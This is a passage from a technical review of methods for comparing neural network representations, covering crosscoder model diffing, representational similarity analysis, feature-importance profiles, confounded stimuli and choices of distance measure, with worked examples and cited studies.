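Minder and colleagues also tested whether these concepts affect behaviour by adding them to the base model's representations, running the remaining layers of the chat model, and measuring how much this closed the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. Near the start of a reply, the more chat-specific half of the top 3,176 BatchTopK slots closed 50 percent of the gap, and the other half closed 6 percent. With the original loss, ranking slots by the lengths of their directions did not identify the ones that affected predictions most. Over whole replies, however, the part of the chat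 model's representations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than all the crosscoder's concepts together, so an accurate list of private concepts can still leave out much of the difference between two models.

Crosscoders can also have the opposite bias. Jiralerspong and Bricken (*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, 2026) point out that the loss covers both networks at once, which favours concepts that help to reconstruct both. In their simulations, crosscoders learned private concepts later than shared ones. In earlier preliminary work, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*) noticed that private slots tend to be active for many stimuli and respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

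Jiralerspong and Bricken's solution is to reserve some slots for each network and prevent them from contributing to the other network's reconstruction. In simulations with known concepts, this recovered more of the concepts private to one network but also mislabelled more shared concepts as private. They consider this a good trade-off for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than a false alarm. It is less attractive for explaining similarity, because each false alarm hides a concept the networks share.

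They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B and found a private concept for American exceptionalism in Llama and several for Chinese government narratives in Qwen. A standard crosscoder found only one broad concept for Chinese government narratives. Because a reserved slot is private by design, they checked the results without using the crosscoder. They trained a linear map between the two models' representations, used it to translate a concept's direction from one model to the other, and added the translated direction to the second model's activations. A language model then judged whether the two models' behaviour changed in the same way. Transfer failed more often for concepts from reserved slots than for the most private-looking concepts from a standard crosscoder. This supports the method, although a transfer can also fail because the linear map is poor.

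Dhimoila and colleagues ran a stricter check on simulated data, where the shared and private factors were known. They simulated two networks with 64 units and 32 factors each. When the networks had eight factors in common, training on reconstruction alone put 2.5 percent of the shared factors in the same slot for both networks. Adding the translation loss raised this to 97.5 percent and still recovered 98.8 percent of the private factors, although the explained variance fell from 0.99 to 0.85. When the networks had no factors in common, a significance test found no shared slots, so the loss had not produced false matches.

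These simulations were easier than real networks in one important respect. Their SAEs had at most 64 slots for 64 units, so the decoders could be injective. When a decoder is injective, perfect translation does imply consistency. The SAEs that Dhimoila and colleagues trained on real vision networks had eight times as many slots as units.

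## Whether a prominent feature is an important one for the computation

It is tempting to read a feature's importance as a measure of how much the network uses it. In their 2026 comparison of language models, Jalouzot and colleagues describe a profile as a summary of how strongly a layer "relies on" each feature. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A feature with high importance separates representations widely.
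2. Representations that lie far apart have more different effects on later layers.
3. The feature therefore matters more to what the network computes.

The first premise is nearly true by definition if the MLEM fits the layer well. The second is an assumption about how later layers work. In the BERT paper, Jalouzot and colleagues support it by arguing that distant representations "can have disparate effects and be thus important for downstream computations". But the conclusion follows only if distant representations do have these effects, and later layers may ignore a large separation or depend heavily on a small one.

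### An easy feature and a hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, studied networks trained on tasks they had designed. In the simplest experiment, a four-layer network received 32 bits and had to report two features of them. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard one was the parity of four other bits, meaning whether the number of ones among them was odd. Parity is hard to learn because flipping any one of the four bits changes the answer, so knowing only three of them doesn't help.

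The network learned to output both features perfectly on inputs that were not in its training data. Each feature had its own output, so the two were equally important to the network's behaviour.

In *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance in the activations of the last layer before the outputs, and the hard feature only around 5 percent. Even the units that carried information about the hard feature tended to respond more to the easy one. In a plot of the two directions with the most variance, the inputs formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature had no visible influence.

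An MLEM would make the contrast look even greater. The BERT profiles are based on the variance of squared distances, which grows with the fourth power of a gap, so a tenfold difference between squared gaps becomes a hundredfold one.

### How an output can depend on a small gap

Suppose the easy feature moves the representation by 3.2 along one axis and the hard feature moves it by 1 along another. These gaps correspond to about a tenfold difference in variance. If the easy output multiplies the first coordinate by 1 and the hard output multiplies the second by 3.2, each output changes by 3.2 when its feature changes. The easy feature's larger gap doesn't affect the hard output, which gives the first coordinate a weight of zero. A feature's effect on an output is its gap multiplied by the weight that later layers give to its direction, but neural distances depend only on the gap.

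Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that the network used both features. For each feature, they computed the difference between the representations predicted with and without it, then shifted the network's representations by a positive or negative multiple of this difference. For every test input, they could flip either the easy or the hard output without changing the other. The hard output flipped after a smaller shift, so the less prominent feature had the larger effect for shifts of equal size.

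Discarding directions with little variance can therefore badly harm a network's performance. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions with the most variance, the network's output was still perfect for the easy feature but fell to chance for the hard one. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) kept 8 of 768 directions in the middle layers of GPT-2, which preserved about 95 percent of the variance but raised the model's perplexity from 47 to 3,441. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave the model as uncertain as it is.) Even keeping 256 directions, with 99.9 percent of the variance, raised perplexity to 145. The damage may have accumulated over several layers.

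### Why the easy feature takes up more of the space

Part of the reason is that networks usually learn easy features first. In this experiment, the variance due to the easy feature kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first, the difference in variance shrank, but the easy feature still accounted for more.

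The other part is that there are more ways to represent a nonlinear feature. A smaller version of the parity problem asks whether exactly one of two bits is 1. One network might have a unit for "at least one" and a unit for "both", and subtract the second from the first. Another might have a unit for "only the first" and one for "only the second", and add them:

| Bits | Exactly one? | Units of the subtracting network | Units of the adding network |
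|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1, 0 | yes | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 0, 1 | yes | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 1 | no | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

Both networks always give the right answer, but the subtracting network places the two "yes" inputs together and the two "no" inputs far apart, while the adding network does the opposite. The RSA score between them is −1, the lowest possible. The answer explains only a third of the variance in each network, although neither network computes anything else. The rest comes from differences between inputs with the same answer.

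To allow for this, Lampinen and colleagues also measured how much variance all the combinations of the relevant bits explained together. The easy feature still explained far more variance when the network had learned both features at the same time, but the difference disappeared when it had learned the hard feature first. The two causes together seem to account for most of the imbalance.

The variance a feature explains depends on more than how hard it is to learn. Features explained less variance if they were rare in the training data or if a Transformer had to report them later in its output. In Transformers trained to report properties of English sentences, just before the output, a noun's identity explained much more variance than whether it was singular or plural, probably because identity had more possible values. The easiest feature also isn't always represented most strongly. Some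 vision networks represented colour most strongly, but residual networks (which add each layer's input to its output) represented shape most strongly in the same images, although colour was easier for both to learn. It would be hard to correct an importance profile for all these influences.

### What comparisons between networks pick up

A hypothetical layer separates inputs only by the easy and hard features, with a larger gap for the easy one. Over many balanced stimuli, its RSA score is 0.89 with a layer that separates only the easy feature and 0.45 with a layer that separates only the hard one.

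Lampinen and colleagues describe the same imbalance in trained networks. A network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature, and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. Networks trained on the same hard task weren't particularly similar to each other. When each network learned either several easy tasks or several hard ones, networks trained on the same hard tasks were less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy tasks with the same input bits.

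An MLEM could correctly explain the first of these similarities, since both networks separate inputs widely by the easy feature. But this similarity doesn't show that the networks do much the same thing, because only one of them can compute parity. A small importance for parity might reveal the difference, but only if the researcher included parity among the features.

A similarity score can also stay high while the units change what they respond to. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) describes a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, with a second objective that pushed its units to specialise in particular digits. As the weight of this objective increased from 0 to 50, the similarity of the units' organisation to the original fell from 1.00 to 0.28. RSA and CKA stayed above 0.93 up to a weight of 10.

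### Distance and effect in language models

The networks in these experiments are tiny, and language models may not behave the same way. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested how six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters respond to changes in their activations. They rotated the activation vector in an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping its length the same, and measured how much the representation changed near the end of the model.

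Small rotations had little effect, but the effect increased suddenly with larger ones. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) had found the same pattern, with regions where the output hardly changes and boundaries where it changes sharply. These regions appeared during training and seemed to correspond to differences in meaning. This supports the idea that later layers treat nearby representations alike. But the effect isn't proportional to how far a representation moves, because a short step across a boundary can change the output more than a long one within a region.

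The direction of the push mattered too. The most responsive directions changed the model's predictions up to about 70 times as much as the least responsive ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also compared directions for single concepts, such as gender or wealth, with mixtures of two. In their fits, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive concepts needs a push about 5 percent longer than either concept alone to have the same effect. Random directions showed no such difference. The models therefore seem somewhat more sensitive to meaningful directions, which is encouraging for methods based on features. But two features with equal gaps can still have very different effects.

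### Computing on encrypted data

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption as a limiting case of how far representation and computation can differ. Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it.

A simple scheme for computing parity on encrypted bits flips each bit if a secret coin toss comes up heads. The encrypted bits look random to anyone who sees only them. The parity of two encrypted bits is the encrypted parity of the originals. It is flipped if exactly one of the two coins came up heads, and correct otherwise. Anyone who knows the coin tosses can therefore recover the true parity, although the computer never had access to it. Fully homomorphic schemes extend this from parity to any calculation.

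If each input were encrypted with new coin tosses, distances between the encrypted representations would be unrelated to any feature of the inputs. An MLEM would then assign parity an importance of about zero, even though the system computes only parity.

Homomorphic encryption shows only that computation doesn't require a readable geometry. Nobody suggests that trained networks encrypt their activations. Such encryption is too slow for many uses, and Lampinen and colleagues take this as a hint that practical constraints push real systems towards simpler representations.

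Ordinary networks can also compute the same function even when the distances between their representations of different inputs are very different. *Not all solutions are created equal* alters a trained digit classifier so that its representations of 1,024 images form a picture of two elephants, while the predicted class of every training image stays the same.

### In defence of distances

The most direct reply to these objections is that prominent features do matter, even if others matter too. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the easy feature had a causal role, and that the network that computed both features resembled the one that computed only the easy feature because they shared part of their computation. Prominence also affects later learning. When they trained new classifiers on a network's representations, and both features were equally reliable predictors of the new label, the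 classifiers relied mainly on the easier one.

Another reply is that the imbalance is a fact about the network. Lampinen and colleagues have some sympathy with this, and accept that "bias" may not be the right word for differences that come from real properties of the features. They object to the inferences that people draw from these differences. The reply seems right when the question is why two sets of distances agree. If they agree mainly because both networks separate the easy feature, that is the correct explanation, whatever else the networks compute. It may also help explain why so many networks resemble one another, since they could all be converging on the easiest features.

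*Not all solutions are created equal* gives a theoretical reason to expect distances to reflect function more closely in networks that are robust to errors in their weights. Suppose that a feature has to change an output by c, using a gap g and an output weight w, so that gw = c. Random errors in the output weights add expected squared error to the output in proportion to g², and random errors in the incoming weights add it in proportion to w². If the two kinds of weight error have suitable relative sizes, the total is smallest when g = w = √c. Features with equal effects on the output then have equal gaps, so distances reflect those effects. Neither good generalisation nor robustness to noise in the inputs has this consequence.

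The proof covers two-layer linear networks, which can't compute parity. It suggests that training methods that favour small weights might make distances reflect function more closely in practice. But Lampinen and colleagues report that the imbalance generally persisted under weight decay, the standard method of this kind.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defends representational similarity in a different sense, as agreement on the task of reconstructing the whole input. Two networks that agree fully on this task must also agree on every simpler task derived from the input, but agreement on a simpler task doesn't guarantee agreement on reconstruction. This defines similarity by the information that representations contain, so it doesn't justify relying on a high but imperfect RSA score.

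### When two networks have the same interpretation

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask when similar representations imply that two networks use the same algorithm. They define an interpretation as a simplified description of a network's computation, and its implementations as all the settings of the weights that fit this description. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. The distance d_interp between two interpretations is the greatest distance from any implementation of one to the nearest implementation of the other.

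Sun and Toneva prove that representational similarity limits this distance from above and below:

$$\frac{d_{\text{repr}} - (\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta)}{\mathrm{Lip}(\rho)+1} \;\le\; d_{\text{interp}} \;\le\; \kappa_1+\kappa_2+d_{\text{repr}}+2\omega+\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta$$

Here d_repr is the error left when linear maps predict each network's representations from the other's. The κ terms measure how much implementations of the same interpretation can differ. If an interpretation is so general that very different networks fit it, κ is large and the upper limit is uninformative, even if d_repr is zero. The lower limit is useful when the representations differ by more than the δ and Δ terms allow, since the interpretations must then differ too.

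The remaining symbols come from the assumptions:

- The two networks' outputs differ by at most Δ.
- In each network, a linear map can predict the outputs from every layer's representation, and the representation from the outputs, with an error below δ.
- A small change in the computation changes the representation by at most Lip(ρ) times as much.
- The distance between implementations depends only on certain observable quantities, which one can recover from the representations with an error below ω.

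The last assumption, that representations reveal the relevant part of the computation, largely takes for granted what is in dispute. Encrypted representations would violate this assumption and that of linear predictability. Linear predictability is also doubtful for the easy and hard features. Together they explain little more than half of the variance, so outputs that reflect only these features would predict the representation poorly. The theorem also doesn't address neural distances. A linear map can stretch a small gap to match a large one, which RSA doesn't allow.

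Sun and Toneva's method, which they derive from the theory, compares groups of networks. For each network, they make variants that keep its interpretation by altering parts that don't affect the task. They then check whether a network is more similar to its own variant than to the other network. The score is 1 if this is true half of the time and 0 if it is always true.

The researchers tested the method on a task with known algorithms, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote four algorithms that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Similarity scores were high for networks with the same algorithm, and averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Comparing representations can thus distinguish algorithms that give the same results, at least when one has many implementations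 of each.

The method also separated GPT-2 from Pythia models on a task where earlier work had found different circuits. Scores averaged 0.13 between the families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. But making the variants required knowing which parts of each model belonged to the circuit, which nobody knows for most tasks.

### Removing one feature at a time

The most convincing test would remove one feature's contribution from a layer and measure both the network's behaviour and its similarity to other networks. In the idealised layer with an easy and a hard feature, the results would be:

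| Feature removed | Output that fails | RSA score with the easy-only layer | RSA score with the hard-only layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Hard | Hard | 1 | 0 |
| Easy | Easy | 0 | 1 |

Removing either feature makes the network lose one output. But removing the hard feature slightly increases the similarity to the easy-only layer, while removing the easy feature eliminates it. We can therefore use the similarity scores to find which feature explains the resemblance, and the outputs to find which features the network uses.

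Several studies have carried out parts of this test. Kondapaneni and colleagues, for example, replaced single concepts in vision networks and measured the change in classification. *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models* (2022) comes closest to the full test. It removed linguistic properties, including the top-level structure of the sentence, from BERT's representations one at a time. Each removal significantly reduced how well the representations predicted human brain activity. The study compared this loss with the loss in decoding accuracy. However, decoding accuracy measures what a probe can still find in the representations, and BERT's own predictions might have changed much more or much less.

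Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, intervened on similarity as a whole. They trained BERT, GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model to keep predicting words well while making brain activity hard to predict from their representations. Control models had the same training, but with the brain scans in shuffled order. On more than 200 linguistic datasets, where performance again depended on probes, the misaligned models did worse overall than the controls, especially on syntax and semantics. The difference was clear for BERT and Llama, but for GPT-2 it narrowly missed significance using one set of brain scans (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent using the other. These results suggest that whatever the models share with the brain is useful, but they don't show which features are responsible.

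Interventions also have weaknesses. Lampinen and colleagues note that researchers usually choose what to alter with methods such as regression and clustering, which already favour prominent features. A strong intervention can also override other mechanisms that normally contribute, so that the altered feature looks like the only cause. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that, across a wide range of methods, altered representations often differ from any that the network produces naturally. The network's response to them may therefore not reflect its normal operation.

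The size of the change also matters. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, constructed directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty about one's limits and overclaiming. They scaled all the directions to the same length and added them to the activations of three language models, at 10 to 50 percent of the activations' typical size. The text changed as intended for almost every pair, which is good evidence that the models respond to these directions. But because all the directions had the same length, the test doesn't show how much the natural differences between opposed concepts contribute to the computation, which may be much smaller than the changes added in the test.

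Removing a feature's natural difference avoids this last problem. For the attachment site in BERT, one could shift the representations at layer 5, where the feature's importance rises sharply, so that sentences with relative clauses on the subject and on the object have the same average representation. Running the remaining layers would then show whether BERT becomes worse at predicting words that depend on the structure, such as the form of the main verb in "The woman who sees the princesses admires the actress". Jalouzot and colleagues acknowledge that a small, localised mechanism could compute a feature perfectly even if the feature has little importance in the layer as a whole. The same removal should therefore be tried on features with low importance and, for comparison, shifts of the same size should be made in random directions.

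## Missing features, confounded stimuli and choices of measurement

Researchers can only remove or shuffle the features on their list. If a network responds to something else that usually accompanies a listed feature, an MLEM attributes the effect to the listed feature, and the MLEM's predictions for new stimuli can still be good.

### A feature left off the list

Suppose that a network separates photographs only by their background, outdoor or indoor, with a distance of 1 between the two. Half of the photographs show animals and half show objects. Ninety percent of the animals are outdoors and 90 percent of the objects are indoors. The researcher lists animacy but doesn't think of the background. How well animacy seems to explain the distances follows in three steps:

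1. Code animals and outdoor backgrounds as +1, and objects and indoor backgrounds as −1. The product of the two codes is +1 for 90 percent of the photographs and −1 for the rest. Its average, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, is the correlation between the features across photographs.
2. Now draw two photographs at random. The codes agree in both with probability 0.81 and in neither with probability 0.01. In these cases, the photographs differ in animacy exactly when they differ in background. The two differences therefore match in 82 percent of pairs and conflict in 18 percent.
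3. The correlation between the differences is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, which is 0.8².

The neural distances in this network are the background differences, so an MLEM with animacy as its only feature scores 0.64, as high as the scores for the middle layers in the 43-model study. Shuffling animacy reduces the score to about zero, so animacy gets an importance of 0.64 even though the network doesn't use it.

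Cross-validation doesn't catch the mistake, because animals are mostly outdoors in the held-out photographs too. Adding the background to the list of features would reduce the importance of animacy to zero, and so would using new photographs in which half of the animals are indoors. But a set that reverses the pattern, with 90 percent of the animals indoors, wouldn't help, because the correlation across photographs would be −0.8, and its square is again 0.64.

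A coarse feature can also be mistaken for a detailed one. *Representational similarity learning reveals a graded multidimensional semantic space* (Cox, Rogers and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the similarities in meaning among 100 items, half of them animate. One dimension, which mainly separates animate from inanimate items, accounted for 81.1 percent of the variance in these similarities, and the next two for 4.4 and 4.0 percent. The paper also simulated brain signals with 24 channels, half of which contained only noise. When the other channels encoded only whether an item was animate, the signals matched the full similarities at least as well as signals that encoded all three dimensions.

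A good match with a detailed description of meaning is weak evidence that a system represents the details. Comparing items within a category is a better test, because a code that only records animacy places all animals at the same point and can't predict which are most alike.

### Networks that look at one pixel

With more than two categories, a confound can imitate the categories in RSA only if it varies with them and the distances between its values resemble the distances between the categories. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such a confound can make very different systems look alike.

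They trained VGG-16 image classifiers on pictures with an added marker, whose position was the same for every picture of a category. The marker was a single pixel, or a patch of five by five pixels in the experiment with monkeys. The networks learned to rely on it entirely. They classified almost perfectly when the marker was present and close to chance when it was absent. Dujmović and colleagues then compared these networks with three systems that process the pictures themselves:

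| Compared with | Pictures | Position of the markers | RSA score with markers present |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 trained on ordinary pictures | 10 categories | Matched to that network's distances between categories | Close to the score between two ordinarily trained networks |
| Inferior temporal cortex of macaques | 3,200 in 8 categories | Matched to the distances in the monkeys' brains | Same as for an ordinarily trained network |
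| Inferior temporal cortex of humans | 910 in 6 categories | Set by hand, with related categories close together | Same as for an ordinarily trained network |

The scores were much lower when the positions did not follow the relations between categories. In the first two experiments, the scores were also low for pictures without markers. The network's architecture therefore can't explain the high scores.

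Dujmović and colleagues arranged the markers to produce a match in their first two experiments. In the first, they searched for positions whose distances had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the target distances. Natural confounds are unlikely to fit so well. The test pictures in that experiment were the five from each category whose activations best matched the category's average, which also favoured a clear result.

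The experiment with human brains is more worrying because the markers' positions didn't depend on any brain data. Markers for animate categories were close together and far from those for inanimate ones, and markers for faces were close to each other. Many real properties may be arranged this way. Dogs resemble cats more than ships in shape, and probably in colour and texture too, so systems that rely on different properties could easily agree.

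An MLEM with the features "animate" and "face" would probably have predicted the distances in both the human brain and the marker network. The conclusion that both separate these categories in these pictures would have been correct. But the network separates them only by the position of one pixel, and would no longer do so if that pixel were removed.

The choice of stimuli can also hide or reveal a difference between two fixed systems. In a simulation, Dujmović and colleagues compared a system in which the similarity of two points depended on the distance between them with one in which it depended on the angle between them at the origin. The systems agreed closely for clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1), because points in different clusters were far apart in both distance and angle. Agreement was low for clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8), which are far apart but lie in the same direction from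 the origin.

### Replies from defenders of RSA

Many users of RSA would answer that it was never meant to identify mechanisms. *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to compare patterns of activity, whether or not the systems represent the stimuli in any meaningful way. Dujmović and colleagues largely accept this. They say their results are not an indictment of RSA itself, and they recommend comparing a system with matrices built from explicit hypotheses, which is close to what an MLEM does.

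A bolder reply is that the distances are the representation, so two systems with the same distances represent the world alike by definition. Even on this definition, the likeness depends on the stimuli, because the marker networks resembled the ordinary ones only on pictures that contained the markers.

Statistical tools offer limited protection against confounded stimuli. The bootstrap and cross-validation methods of Schütt and colleagues treat new stimuli as more samples from the same population, in which animals would still mostly appear outdoors.

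In a debate about networks as models of human vision, the psychologists Bradley Love and Robert Mok cited causal evidence from an experiment that replaced the activations in one layer of a network with a linear transformation of human brain activity. The network still recognised objects more often than chance. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, object that accuracy fell from about 80 percent to below 10 percent in one experiment, and from about 58 percent to below 2 percent in another. They also argue that if shape and texture are correlated in the pictures, a linear map could translate the brain's information about shape into the network's information about texture. This second objection would apply even if accuracy had stayed high.

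We don't yet know whether confounds explain the published similarities between networks and brains. Dujmović and colleagues say that their experiments can't settle the question, because nobody has identified the confounds in the standard sets of pictures. Bowers and colleagues cite findings that the agreement falls sharply for unfamiliar objects and after deliberate changes to the pictures. These findings show that the scores depend on the stimuli, but not which property of the stimuli is responsible. Both groups recommend controlled experiments that vary one property at a time.

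### Equivalent networks that look different

The opposite error is also possible. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes networks that perform the same task equally well but have different representational distances. Its simplest example has four units that each respond most strongly to a different stimulus orientation, spaced 90 degrees apart. These preferred orientations can all be rotated together by an angle φ, and a linear readout can recover the stimulus orientation exactly for every φ.

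Test this network with stimuli at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The inner product between neighbouring stimuli is sin φ cos φ, and between opposite stimuli it is zero. The squared distances are then:

| Two stimuli | φ = 0° | φ = 45° |
|---|---|---|
| 90 degrees apart | 2 | 1 |
| 180 degrees apart | 2 | 2 |

At φ = 0°, all stimuli are equally far apart, so the difference in orientation explains nothing. At φ = 45°, the difference in orientation predicts the order of the distances perfectly. The researcher would report that orientation is unimportant in one network and very important in the other, even though both networks contain the same information.

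This example depends on testing only four orientations. Rotating the preferred orientations has the same effect on the distances as rotating all the stimuli the other way. With many evenly spaced orientations, the rotation only moves distances among pairs with the same difference in orientation, so the feature's importance stays nearly the same. RSA would still show a difference, because it compares the networks pair by pair. Averaging over many pairs is an advantage of importance profiles here, provided that the stimuli cover the range evenly.

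### Choosing a distance

Jalouzot and colleagues chose Euclidean distance for their 43 language models because it is simple and interpretable, and they mention cosine, correlation and Mahalanobis distances as alternatives. These distances can give different results because each leaves out different information.

Cosine distance, one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, ignores their length. Suppose changing a sentence from present to past triples the length of its vector without changing its direction, while changing the noun turns the vector by 90 degrees. The cosine distance between present and past is then zero, so tense has no importance under this measure, although it does under Euclidean distance.

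Correlation distance also removes each vector's mean. Van den Bosch and colleagues explain that it is half the squared Euclidean distance between the mean-centered vectors after each has been scaled to length 1. They warn that this scaling can make two stimuli that barely activate a system seem far apart. If both vectors contain only noise, their correlation is about 0 and their distance about 1, even though the vectors contain no information that distinguishes the stimuli.

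The Mahalanobis distance measures differences relative to the noise, which makes sense for brain recordings. An artificial network usually has no noise, and using the variation between stimuli instead can remove the differences in importance between features. In the two-unit layer with a gap of 4 for tense and 3 for the noun, the standard deviations across the four sentences are 2 and 1.5. Dividing by them makes both gaps 2, so tense and noun become equally important whatever the original gaps were.

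When one of the systems is a brain, noise pushes the measured patterns apart in random directions, which makes distances too large on average. If the noise has the same distribution for every stimulus and is independent between stimuli, every squared distance grows by the same expected amount, so the order of the expected distances stays the same. Otherwise the order can change. For that case, Van den Bosch and colleagues recommend cross-validated distances, which multiply the difference between two patterns in one recording by the corresponding difference in another, so that the errors cancel on average.

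The choice of correlation measure for comparing predicted and actual distances also matters. An MLEM predicts the same distance for many pairs, and van den Bosch and colleagues point out that the usual Spearman correlation gives higher scores to models that predict many ties. They prefer ρ_a, which averages over all ways of breaking the ties at random. If a model predicts only two distances, each for half of the pairs, and the actual distances are all different, ρ_a is about 13 percent lower than Spearman's correlation. Using Spearman's correlation to compare a short list of features with a long one could therefore unfairly favour the short one.

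No distance is best for every purpose. Dujmović and colleagues cite a comparison on brain data in which the choice of distance significantly affected the measured similarity, and the best choice differed between studies but not between brain regions within a study. *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) argues that different similarity measures match different mechanisms in networks and brains, and that nothing determines which of them is relevant to recognising objects. The minimum check for a feature-based explanation is whether the leading features stay the same under two or three reasonable distances.

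### A few very large activations

In some language models, a few units have very large activations, which affect cosine and Euclidean distance differently. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding a third unit with an activation of 100 for both stimuli raises the similarity to 0.9999 but leaves their Euclidean distance unchanged. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) attributes the high similarity between certain parts of unrelated images to large values in the same few units.

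The Euclidean distance is still 1.41, because the third unit is the same for both stimuli. But if its activation is 100 for one stimulus and 110 for the other, the distance rises to 10.1, nearly all of it due to that unit. Subtracting each unit's average over the stimuli corrects the cosine similarity when the third unit is constant, but doesn't help when it varies.

*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) compared the directions that represent negation in four languages. In the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3, a single unit accounted for most of the length of these directions and substantially inflated the cosine similarity between languages, so the study set this unit to zero before comparing the directions.

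However, setting such units to zero can remove information that the model uses. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that units with extreme values across many inputs often help a model to predict frequent words. Removing them reduced accuracy in some models but not in others, such as OPT-13B. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) redesigned two small language models, with 160 and 290 million parameters, to include a separate, protected channel for their answer. The large activations reappeared inside the new channel, which suggests that they have a function. Reporting the importances with and without these units seems more informative than choosing one version, since the difference shows how much of the geometry depends on them.

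### Which token, and which text

According to *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025), these large values tend to occur at the start of a text and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. They appear in the early layers, persist through the middle ones and diminish in the last. The 43-model study took its sentence vectors from the final full stop, so one or two units could have strongly influenced its distances. These values can't have completely hidden the effect of the features, since the MLEMs predicted best in the middle layers, but they may account for some of the variation in distances that the features didn't explain.

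When Jalouzot and colleagues instead joined the vectors of all the tokens, word identity dominated the distances, because the squared distance between joined vectors is the sum of the squared distances at every position. Suppose that replacing a word moves that word's vector by 10 and the full stop's by 1, while changing the sentence's structure moves every vector by 1. The two changes then have equal effects at the full stop. But in a ten-token sentence, the new word adds at least 101 to the squared distance between joined vectors, and the new structure adds 10.

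Both results are correct. The joined vectors describe everything the layer holds about the sentence, while the full stop's vector describes the information that has reached the end of the sentence. But Jalouzot and colleagues kept the version in which the linguistic features they wanted to study mattered more, so their finding about syntax in the middle layers doesn't describe those layers as a whole.

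The choice of text also limits which features can appear important. A property that never varies in the stimuli has an importance of zero, even if the network responds to it strongly. Every sentence in the 43-model study contains a relative clause and one of two verbs, so the profiles can't show how these models separate questions from statements or news from poetry. Jalouzot and colleagues acknowledge that their sentences cover only certain constructions and suggest repeating the comparison with natural text.

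Natural material has the opposite weakness of being hard to control. Bowers and colleagues quote two vision scientists, Nicole Rust and Anthony Movshon, who argued in 2005 that the statistics of natural images are too complex and too poorly understood for well-controlled experiments. The same is true of ordinary text. Researchers could use natural text to find which properties account for much of the geometry, then use generated sentences to separate the properties that usually occur together.

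### Judging what is left unexplained

Whether a score of 0.6 is excellent or poor depends on the noise ceiling, the best score that any model could reach given the noise in the measurements. If half of the variance in a set of measured distances is noise, even the true distances would have a correlation of only √0.5 ≈ 0.71 with the measured ones, so 0.6 is a good result. In brain studies, researchers estimate the ceiling from how well each person's distances agree with the average of the other people's.

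An artificial network that gives the same output every time it processes the same input has no measurement noise, so its ceiling is 1. A score of 0.6 then leaves 64 percent of the variation in the ranks unexplained, and all of it has a cause in the network or the method. The features may be incomplete, or the formula may combine them wrongly. One can tell these apart by asking how well increasingly flexible predictions would do:

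1. Measure how much of the variation in squared distances the MLEM explains.
2. Replace its prediction for each pair with the average squared distance of all pairs that differ in the same features. This is the best that any formula based on unsigned differences can do, so an improvement means that the MLEM's formula or weights are wrong.
3. Average only over pairs with the same feature values, for example separating two animals from two objects. A further improvement means that the differences alone leave out information about the listed features, as in the layer where two features moved the representation in similar directions.
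4. Whatever is still unexplained comes from properties that are not on the list.

For the photographs, the MLEM explains 41 percent of the variation (0.64²), and neither kind of averaging explains more. The remaining 59 percent must therefore come from a missing feature. With many features, some groups will contain only a few pairs, so the averages have to be computed on one set of stimuli and tested on another.

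The ceiling falls below 1 if the question is about a type of network rather than a single copy. Copies trained from different random seeds don't have identical distances, and no list of features can predict these random differences. The agreement between copies then sets the ceiling, as agreement between people does for human data. Dujmović and colleagues used this kind of ceiling in their first experiment with markers. The marker network came close to it, so a score near the ceiling doesn't prove that two systems respond to the same properties.

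When the score is well below the ceiling, a researcher can look for missing features by listing the pairs whose actual distance differs most from the predicted one and checking what they have in common. Among the photographs, these would include pairs of animals that the network places far apart, always with one animal indoors and the other outdoors.
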